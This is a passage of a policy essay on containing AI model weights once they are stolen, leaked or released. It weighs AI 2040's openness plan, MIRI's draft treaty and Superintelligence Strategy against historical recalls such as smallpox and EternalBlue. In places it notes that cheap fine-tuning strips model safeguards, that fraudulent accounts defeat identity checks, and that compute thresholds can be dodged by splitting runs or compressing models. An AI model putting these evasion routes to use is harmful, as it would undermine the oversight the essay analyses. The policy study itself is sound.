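| Researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside | About 14% |

AI 2040 calls these guesses very rough and says its authors are not security experts. If the figures are approximately right, the middle arrangement gives up most of the benefits of openness and still leaks almost half of the progress, because researchers can carry ideas home in their heads. The strictest arrangement protects ideas much better, but outsiders have to trust a few isolated auditors. AI 2040 recommends publication because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

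The two governments also try to reduce the damage by holding back new algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through additional chips, because ideas spread more easily than chips. Where better methods are necessary, they favour those that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only at very large scale or need huge libraries of practice tasks.

In *AI 2040*, some developers think they could build AI that goes on learning on the job from fairly little data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice it and start to argue about it. The method would be worth a great deal of money, but the safety checks assume that a model doesn't change after testing. It would also be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Public debate may well lead to a better decision about whether companies should use the method, but it can't stop a covert project from using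 the published research.

### The objection about modest hardware

The plan's harshest critics think that published research could defeat the limit on chips. One reader of the launch post argued that if researchers can keep communicating freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controls on giant data centres would then be no help. The reader pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. The reader proposed that only researchers with a security clearance should learn about advanced methods, and that passing them on should be a serious crime.

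One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, on top of the usual harms of restricting speech. He was open to a stricter version if it had enough political support and someone could limit the disadvantages. Another participant asked how secrecy would save the deal. Under the critic's proposal, both governments would know the efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly on hardware too small for the other to find.

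That question is a fair objection to the critic's proposal, but it doesn't show that publication is safe. Publishing the algorithm would extend the ability to misuse it from two governments to everyone. Another participant thought smaller laboratories were unlikely to find such an algorithm because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no evidence for that number. How much progress depends on scale is the most important factual question in the exchange. The AI Futures Project itself asks for research into how much software progress would slow down if governments limited large experiments.

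A less extreme version of the objection seems stronger. Another reader wrote that AI 2040 wrongly assumes nobody can use new techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Some evidence already supports this objection. Further training made Kimi K3 much better at a test of building attacks, though that took a large cluster, which few people could get under the deal. But the s1 experiment needed only about $20 of computing. If a published method costs that little, anyone with an old open model can apply it. AI 2040's preference for methods that work only at large scale would therefore protect against small actors as well as covert projects.

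The interviewer replied that publication might not make companies less eager to do research, because researchers like to publish and a company that moves first may profit before others catch up. According to the interviewer, Romeo Dean, another author, found this persuasive and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to "come from the regulatory side".

One critic doubts that regulators can manage this and gives a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic expects regulators to slow algorithmic progress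 by a factor of two at most.

### The time limit

Alexander gives several reasons why the governments can't take as long as they like. One is that agreements break down. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and pandemics. And a covert project, if there is one, gets closer to success every year.

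The remaining reason is that a dangerous model needs less and less hardware. Alexander writes that AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only academic hardware. At that point anyone could hide enough chips, and no government could be sure the others were keeping the deal. Some cheap measures would slow this trend, but he thinks stopping it entirely might take authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown.

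Suppose training a dangerous model takes 20 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, and better algorithms keep reducing that number. The table shows how long it takes until a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a laboratory with 1,000, could train the same model.

| Computing power needed halves every | Until 500,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, the historical rate | 3.5 years | 9.5 years |
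| 16 months | 7 years | 19 years |
| 24 months | 11 years | 29 years |

If regulators can only halve the rate of progress, as the critic expects, the covert project reaches this level in seven years. To delay this for a decade, they would have to slow progress to just over a third of its original speed. These figures assume that the project can use all the improvements, so they overstate the danger if a third of progress stays secret. They also leave out better chips, which would fit the 1,000 H100-equivalents into fewer machines.

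The plan has another weakness if the deal ends early. Tom Davidson, the researcher who answered Kokotajlo about Vitalik Buterin's defences, calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly start using them for the research it had forbidden. AI 2040 acknowledges that a version that mainly limited the number of chips would deal with this and be easier to enforce.

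Some readers would go further and dismantle the chip industry, including the factories and the machines that equip them. One estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years. An author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips might win in a world that has given up advanced computing, while it would gain little in a world full of licensed data centres.

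That reply is about relative capability. Absolute capability matters more for models already in circulation, and on that measure the readers' proposal has an advantage. Under Plan A, factories go on making better chips, and a holder of old weights needs to obtain only a few of them. If the factories closed, the chips that can run those weights would gradually wear out, and replacements would be hard to find.

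## Two proposals to restrict weights, chips and research

AI 2040 leaves research public and relies mainly on counting chips. Two proposals from 2025 would restrict more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls on governments to keep both chips and weights away from terrorists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, also wants to ban large training runs and some AI research. Neither proposal can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but both include controls that could make such a model harder to use.

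### Deterrence for great powers, denial for terrorists

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny them the capability in three ways.

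One proposed measure, compute security, would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips remain at their recorded locations. New firmware, the software built into a chip, could let the chip estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. The chip could then disable itself if someone smuggled it abroad or failed to renew its authorisation.

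In support, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to create a model and its benchmark scores. This is a good reason to control the chips used to train models, but a weaker reason to expect those controls to contain a published model, since they would mostly limit how many copies a holder can run.

Information security protects the weights themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They consider security against superpowers implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and expelling them would drive talent abroad. They also list stealing weights among the steps rivals might take against each other. Each theft would add another organisation that has to keep the same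 weights from terrorists.

They think the public release of weights that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival, because such weights would be "irreversibly proliferated". They propose an international ban on releasing models as capable as an expert virologist. Developers could test for this between training and release, so nobody would have to predict a model's abilities in advance. But the ban would have to cover every country that can train such a model, and once one has been released, the ban could only prevent the release of later models.

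The last lever, AI security, consists of safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that a virologist can get help that an anonymous user can't. Someone who has the weights can bypass or remove all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to be presumed partly liable if someone uses their model to cause serious harm. This liability could still discourage developers from publishing dangerous weights, at least in countries whose courts would enforce it.

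Like Toner, they see nonproliferation as a way to buy time for defences such as stockpiles of protective equipment and more resilient infrastructure.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

MIRI's draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, describes its drafters as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues thought it would work technically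 if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column of the table converts each limit into training tokens for a model like Mistral Large 4, assuming six operations per active parameter per token.

| Limit | Operations | Rule | Training tokens for Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
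| Monitored Threshold | 10²² | Larger runs need inspectors' approval | 32 billion |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ | No larger run on an existing model | 320 billion |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ | No larger run at all | 3.2 trillion |

The draft would have outlawed a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same limits.

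Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above the Strict Threshold in mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, and Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using those is not feasible. The draft therefore lets people keep running existing models, open or closed, but restricts large modifications. None of its fifteen articles forbids publishing an existing model's weights, although an appendix recommends that the United States and China agree on standards for open weights that could help with biological and similar weapons.

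Removing a model's safeguards takes far too little computing to reach these limits. The s1 training run, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400 of the level at which monitoring begins. Training Mistral Large 4 on 300 million tokens, as many as in the largest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, would take less than 1% of that level. The limit on post-training would apply to large rounds of reinforcement learning, perhaps including the one that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro. The definitions leave open whether several smaller runs on the same model count together. If each run counts separately, ten groups could stay under the limit by each training the model a little and passing it on.

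The draft also restricts research. It would bar governments from allowing anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited work, which could include methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and designs for better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it here because of an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, training that takes 16 chips today would take one chip in about two and a half years.

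The draft's limits on research probably do the most to address weights already in circulation, since anyone with a copy could use a cheap new training method to improve it. *Article VIII* on the book's website also covers research that makes AI more efficient to use. That presumably includes better compression, which made it possible to run a trillion-parameter model on a desktop computer.

However, if a halt forbids training better models, a stolen copy of the best one no longer falls behind, so a leak would matter for as long as the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues recommend better security at AI projects as a preparatory step, but the articles don't require companies to protect existing weights.

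### An eight-chip server and the monitoring threshold

The draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A server with eight H100s is at half of each limit. It can run the published 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, though only on short texts, and its owner would not have to declare it, even after adding two chips to make room for longer texts. A cluster of sixteen H100s would still be within both limits and could run the more accurate 8-bit version, which needs about 1,260 gigabytes including its cache.

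An owner of eight newer B200 chips would have to declare them, because each has more than twice the memory of an H100 and together they exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The four B200s that Mistral recommends for its model would probably stay below it. Kimi K3 needs 24 H100s, which would exceed the limit, but a holder who compressed K3 as heavily as Unsloth compressed Mistral's model would stay below it.

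Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. The table uses their estimates of training speed and of how soon authorities could register clusters of each size after the agreement starts. The last column assumes ten H100s per copy of Mistral Large 4.

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² | Days to 10²³ | Days to 10²⁴ | Authorities register clusters by | Copies |
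|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 1,169 | 11,691 | Never | 0 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 73 | 731 | Year 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | Day 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | Day 10 | 100 |

Raising the threshold to 100 would exempt many owners from the inspections and let the authorities finish in months. But the owner of an undeclared cluster could then complete a banned training run in 117 days, or host ten copies of Mistral's model.

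Lowering the threshold would give the authorities many more places to search. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put it at eight chips, though he said it was unclear whether anyone could find the smaller data centres. The server would still be exempt if the rule covered only clusters above the threshold, as it does in the published draft. Setting the threshold below eight would include the server, but would probably also bring in many more university laboratories and small companies.

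No such adjustment would reach someone who runs a compressed model on a desktop computer. According to MIRI, an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a rule strict enough to cover that desktop would soon cover people who play video games. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

The present line also leaves a gap, because sixteen H100s need two years to reach the limit on training a new model but only 73 days to reach the limit on post-training. Memory makes post-training on so few chips harder. If memory use scales as it does for Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model takes about 8 terabytes, or more than 100 H100s. Low-rank adaptation needs much less memory.

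### Substitutes for recall

A government that can't recall a model's weights can still make them harder to find or run. The simplest way is to order hosting sites to remove the files, which keeps them from people who hear about the model later and don't know where else to look. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, as Meta found with LLaMA. It might work somewhat better for today's largest models, because K3's files are about 200 times as large as the LLaMA version that Willison put on his laptop, and fewer people will keep a spare copy. But one person willing to share the files can keep them available. Sites already respond to copyright notices and court orders, but the MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to remove existing weights.

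Checks on cloud customers would reach more of the relevant actors, since a small actor that wants its own copy of K3 would probably rent the chips. A provider could verify customers' identities and look for signs of an unapproved model. Scher and colleagues note that cloud companies commonly collect some information about what customers run, and they want governments to build on this now. The monitoring they propose would not catch someone running a copy of K3, because it looks for forbidden training and their proposal allows old models to be run. Identity checks also miss anyone who owns a server, and Anthropic's experience suggests that determined customers can get around them with fraudulent accounts.

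Chips that run only approved models would go further than either proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need regular authorisation, connect only to approved chips, or switch between training and inference only with permission. None of these functions would identify the model, so a chip would also have to check a digital signature on the weights before loading them. Any fine-tuning or compression changes the file and invalidates the signature, so honest users would need approval for every version they made.

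The hardware for this isn't ready. The H100 has security features that protect companies' data, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose adapting them through firmware updates. But owners can refuse an update, and Scher points out that a state with physical possession of the chips may be able to tamper with them. A 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others at the Center for a New American Security estimated that developing robust enough mechanisms would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues rely on that estimate, and by November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They add one to two years for refitting chips that governments have already located, so work that began in November 2025 would finish between late 2028 and late 2032. The mechanisms would still not cover hidden chips or ordinary computers.

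Governments could also wait for untracked chips to wear out. Of these measures, only this one affects hardware nobody can find, and it works only if the owners can't buy replacements. The MIRI draft would make replacements harder to get by tracking every new AI chip from the factory and forbidding the resale of parts from broken ones. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip's life cycle is typically only a few years, but owners often retire chips because better ones are available, and someone with no alternative would keep them longer. If half of the remaining chips failed every five years, someone who hid 100 and needed ten to run a model could keep it running for almost 17 years.

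This measure doesn't currently exist, because anyone whose chips fail can buy newer and faster ones. Under the draft, people could still buy ordinary computers, which can run a sufficiently compressed model. The ban on better chip designs would slow improvement in these computers only if it also covered consumer chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest extending the ban to consumer chips if those chips threaten verification.

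### Objections and replies

The MIRI draft would let governments interview researchers, track where they work and punish them for publishing. How many people this would affect depends on how far the controls reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, 70,000 people at the main conferences, and millions or tens of millions with basic technical knowledge. They cite American secrecy rules for nuclear research as a precedent, but acknowledge that nobody has settled whether those rules are constitutional when they cover information that private citizens produce. The US government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided the question.

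They reply that the current path is more dangerous to freedom. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their proposal would also limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several states. But they think developers are unlikely to make a superintelligence obedient any time soon, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The comparison also doesn't justify keeping the powers if superintelligence turns out to be far away.

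*Superintelligence Strategy* asks for less, but it has similar problems on a smaller scale. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to relax the laws that limit background checks, and to tell AI companies about dismissed employees judged to be serious security risks. Someone wrongly judged a risk might never work in the field again. As their main concessions to openness, they reject government licensing of AI models, which they think would adapt too slowly, and propose giving verified researchers access to models' dangerous abilities.

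The MIRI draft also concentrates power among states. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. They could amend the agreement for everyone, while other member countries could only make suggestions. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sabotage or military strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, can act quickly because it is small, and can admit more members. Each of the two governments could also veto the other's proposals, but this would protect smaller countries only when the two disagree.

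The same veto weakens enforcement. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either government could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues would compensate with evidence from other sources, including each side's intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. They would also allow a state to act against a violator without the council's prior approval. Scher calls verification of the research restrictions one of the plan's weak points, though he and his colleagues think a legal ban would stop most researchers, who want to keep their jobs and obey the law.

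These tools work much better against a secret data centre than against a single server. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any country, and it permits sabotage and military action only to prevent superintelligence. The threat of mutual sabotage, which deters governments with large projects, would not deter a criminal group with only eight chips and a copy of Mistral Large 4. The local police would have to find the group under either proposal, and its server would not appear on any register under the MIRI draft.

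## Past attempts to recall dangerous materials and files

Governments and international bodies have sometimes tried to recall something dangerous, meaning to make it unavailable to people who already had it. The recall of the smallpox virus has been the most successful, though it is incomplete. Recall is harder when the holders are harder to find or the thing is easier to copy, as with the files for a printable gun, a set of stolen American hacking tools and the know-how behind nuclear weapons.

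### The smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. By then the virus survived mainly in laboratory freezers.

WHO had started looking for these stocks in 1975. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, WHO's own history of the campaign, describes how WHO staff wrote to 181 governments and the directors of 823 laboratories, and searched medical journals for papers by anyone who had worked with the virus. All but five governments replied. The search found 75 laboratories with the virus, and WHO asked all except a few approved centres to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

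| Date | Laboratories known to hold the virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| July 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1980 | 6 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1982 | 3 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

Most laboratories kept smallpox virus mainly to compare it with samples from suspected cases, so they had little reason to refuse to give it up once the disease was gone. A 1978 outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, also helped persuade them. It killed one person, and the head of the laboratory took his own life. By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up. The last objections, from South Africa's health ministry, ended once scientists could study the virus's genes without keeping live virus.

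WHO relied on the laboratories to report honestly, but even honest laboratories made mistakes. Virologists at several of them declared that they had no smallpox virus and later found some. Forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979, and WHO's history warned that others might remain in freezers after everyone who remembered them had left. In July 2014, more than thirty years after the official list had shrunk to two laboratories, staff clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found six vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox. Two of them contained live virus.

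Those two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still have their stocks. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set 30 June 1999 as the date for destroying them, but then repeatedly put off the decision. WHO says the stocks are being kept temporarily for essential research. Biosafety experts convened by WHO visit both sites every two years, according to the medical article *Smallpox*. These visits can't establish whether a government has another stock elsewhere. Former Soviet scientists later said that their country had secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while it was an approved holder. Third World Network, an advocacy group, points out that the available WHO records don't distinguish countries that destroyed their virus from countries that transferred it.

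The recall also can't prevent someone from making the virus again. In 2018 a Canadian-led team published an account of making horsepox, a related virus, in the laboratory. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, had already argued that science could re-create smallpox or something similar, and that this was one reason not to destroy the last stocks. The possibility of re-creation makes the recall less valuable, but it is still useful because taking a vial from a freezer is much easier than making a virus. Making one needs expertise, equipment and supplies that governments can try to control. WHO limits how much of the smallpox genome other laboratories may hold, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Protecting the world from smallpox therefore depends increasingly on these controls rather than on counting vials.

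### Printable gun files

On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, published the files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic handgun. Three days later, the US State Department demanded that Cody Wilson, the group's founder, take down these files and nine others. UNC School of Law's *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department considered the files to be weapons technical data, which US export law restricts.

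Wilson complied, but people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, many of them through Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand. "I mean, we win," he told Popular Science (2013). *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013) reported that the files were available on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, the day after he withdrew them. The site said it had never removed a torrent because of outside pressure in almost ten years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. The files were supposedly its most popular download at the time, and Gizmodo thought the order would make more people want them.

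The recall was hopeless because so many people had copies. If 100,000 people had the files and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reposting them, ten would do so on average, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. Some people probably downloaded the files more than once, so there may have been fewer holders, but even with 20,000 the chance that nobody would repost them is only 14%.

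Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech, and federal courts refused to suspend the order while the case continued. In June 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish the files. They went back online in late July, but within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson responded by selling the files to individual customers. In 2020 the government set out to move most controls on such files to the Commerce Department, whose rules also restrict posting them online. Another Seattle judge blocked the move for the gun files, and an appeals court lifted that block in 2021.

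Six years of litigation settled little beyond who could lawfully publish the files, and people willing to ignore the law could get them throughout. Legal restrictions still have some use, since many people will not search for an illegal copy. But other designers have since published designs for better guns, so removing every copy of the Liberator would now achieve very little. A recall of AI weights would also achieve little if another open model could do the same things.

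### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Its most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows to take control of other computers on a network.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a patch for the flaw | 0 |
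| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

Nobody could recall the stolen NSA tools once they were public. The patch came out before the leak because, according to press reports, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. The agency had used the flaw behind EternalBlue for years without telling the company. Anyone who installed the patch promptly was safe from EternalBlue a month before other attackers could download it.

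Many organisations did not install Microsoft's patch. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, encrypted files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The infected hospital computers either lacked the patch or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Luckily for the defenders, the attackers had left a weakness in their program. WannaCry checked a web address before it ran, and when a British security researcher registered that address, most copies switched off and the attack slowed.

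NotPetya came six weeks later, after publicity about WannaCry had given everyone another reason to update. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. It started in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could give it access to patched ones on the same network. A company that had patched 95% of its machines might therefore still be vulnerable.

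EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so patching that flaw removed much of its value. A stolen AI model that is good at hacking can look for new flaws in any software its holder chooses, so no single patch would have the same effect. But if the developer notices the theft, it can run its own copy of the model on widely used software, find many of the flaws that the thief is likely to find, and report them. It can also search faster than most thieves because it has far more chips. A developer planning an open release can do this search first and delay publication until users have installed the patches.

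Both methods use the adaptation buffer, and neither helps people whose equipment never gets updates. They are also mostly limited to software. If a developer discovers that its model can help someone make a dangerous biological virus, it cannot send everyone a patch.

### Uninventing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the atomic bomb could be uninvented, although people often say it can't be because the physics is in too many books. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. Someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how, and a child with written instructions would still have to practise. If making nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge, that knowledge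 could disappear when the last people who have it die without training successors.

One piece of evidence is that physicists badly underestimated how hard it would be to build the first atomic bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected to be hard.

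The book version of the article, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, describes several later programmes that also struggled, even with detailed information about a working bomb. The Soviet Union tried to copy the American design using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also tried to copy it, with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master part of it.

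Iraq had money, computers and a large collection of published research, and it bought many specialised machines from Western companies. But international inspectors who examined its weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War found that a shortage of skilled people had held it back.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace judgement gained from real tests, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Such judgement seems to weaken quickly without testing. During a three-year pause in tests that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the others came to trust their computer programs more. A later test showed that the programs had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that if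 all design and production stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would largely have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the documents.

They qualify this in several ways. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not. Civilian nuclear power and ordinary military work would keep some of the relevant skills alive. They also could not rule out someone finding a simpler route to a crude weapon. The evidence is also less clear than it looks. Nearly every programme had to produce its own nuclear material, so the total time is a poor measure of how long the design took. Some of the designers may have stressed the importance of judgement because they opposed a ban on testing.

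Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they never had to build it. The experiment shows how much explicit knowledge was already public, but it doesn't test whether a small team could have solved the manufacturing problems that occupied thousands of people elsewhere.

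The writer Jonathan Schell accepted that knowledge of nuclear weapons is permanent. Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, replies that a former nuclear power may find it very hard to relearn what it could once do. They disagree less than it seems, because relearning could be possible and still take many years.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea by treating irreversibility as a spectrum, measured by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. A country that dismantles its warheads but keeps the parts is near the reversible end, while one that has also given up its factories, materials and expertise is near the irreversible end. He concedes that a state could probably rearm if it was determined enough and didn't care about the time or cost, so he looks for adequate irreversibility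 instead of a guarantee. He also separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention, since a country that no longer sees any value in nuclear weapons has little reason to relearn how to make them.

An incomplete recall of AI models could likewise be worthwhile if it made misuse slow and expensive. But a person who has kept a copy of a model's weights only has to load the file, whereas a country that has lost its bomb designers has to rebuild a whole industry, and other countries may notice while it does so.

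### Whether weights carry the skill

MacKenzie's 1996 book called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Many AI programs at the time worked from rules written by people, and nobody could write down rules for what experts did by feel. Language models largely avoid this problem because they learn from examples. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, so nobody has to state the rules it ends up using, and its developers usually can't state them afterwards.

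A weights file is therefore more like an experienced bomb designer than like the description Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. But a designer takes years to train an apprentice, while the file can be copied to a thousand sites within days and doesn't forget, retire or die. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge spreading slowly and fading when nobody uses it, and neither is true of weights.

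How much skill the holder must add depends on the task. A model can carry out nearly all of a cyberattack itself. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack without human help, and people can run it with free software by following public instructions. In biology, a model can only tell a person what to do. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices advised by good models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, so the models' instructions did not fully replace practical skill. This may change as models get better at coaching people through practical problems, or if laboratories that take instructions from a computer become common.

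The know-how for training new models, unlike the skills of a finished model, is still partly in people's heads. A halt of several decades, such as MIRI proposes, could erode it the way MacKenzie and Spinardi expected bomb-design knowledge to erode. But a stored model that can do AI research keeps some of its makers' expertise, and people who had never trained a large model could learn it from that model. Governments that want the expertise to fade would therefore have to worry about copies of old models as well as researchers.

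### When a recall can work

Smallpox met most of the conditions for a successful recall. The virus had few holders, WHO had identified nearly all of them, and most were willing to give it up. Copying the virus required a suitable laboratory, and no one at the time could make it from scratch. The table compares the four cases.

| Condition | Smallpox virus | Gun files | NSA tools after publication | Nuclear weapons know-how |
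|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes, 75 laboratories | No | No | Yes, a small number of states |
| Known holders | Mostly | No | No | Mostly |
| Costly copying | Yes | No | No | Yes, it takes years of practice |
| Costly re-creation | Yes at first, less so now | No | Yes, but copies were free | Yes |
| Willingness to give it up | Mostly | No | No | Rarely |
| Outcome | Two official holders, some forgotten vials | Copies remained available | Patches reduced the value | Largely untried |

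South Africa is the main exception in the last column, since it built a small nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it around 1990. It could have kept its bombs, but its government decided they were no longer worth having, which suggests that willingness can matter more than technical difficulty.

Of these conditions, the number of holders has a particularly large effect if a recall has to reach all of them. If each of *n* holders independently complies with probability *q*, the chance that all of them comply is *q*ⁿ. When *q* is 99%, that chance is 98% for 2 holders, 47% for 75, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

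By that standard the smallpox recall had poor odds, and the vials found in 2014 show that it missed some. It was still very valuable because a forgotten vial remains a single vial. A missed holder matters more the easier the material is to copy. If a recall of AI weights reached 99,999 out of 100,000 holders, the last one could post the file and undo the effort in a day.

The holders who matter most are probably the least willing to comply with a recall. WHO persuaded 57 laboratories to give up the smallpox virus by July 1977, but almost fifty years later it has not persuaded the United States and Russia to destroy their stocks. The holders who comply first are those with the least use for the material. If an AI model were recalled, the first to comply would be companies and hobbyists who had moved on to a newer one, while a group that wanted to misuse the model would keep it.

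### Scoring the four ways models get out

The same conditions give quite different results depending on whether a model got out by theft, leak, distillation or open release. In the table, the thief is a state that has kept the model secret, the leaker has posted the model online, and the distiller is a company that has not published the result.

| Condition | Stolen | Leaked | Distilled | Openly released |
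|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Known holders | Perhaps | No | Mostly | No |
| Costly copying | No | No | No | No |
| Costly re-creation | Yes, but a large state can afford it | Only until a similar model is public | Less costly, if the company keeps the answers | Only until another developer publishes a similar model |
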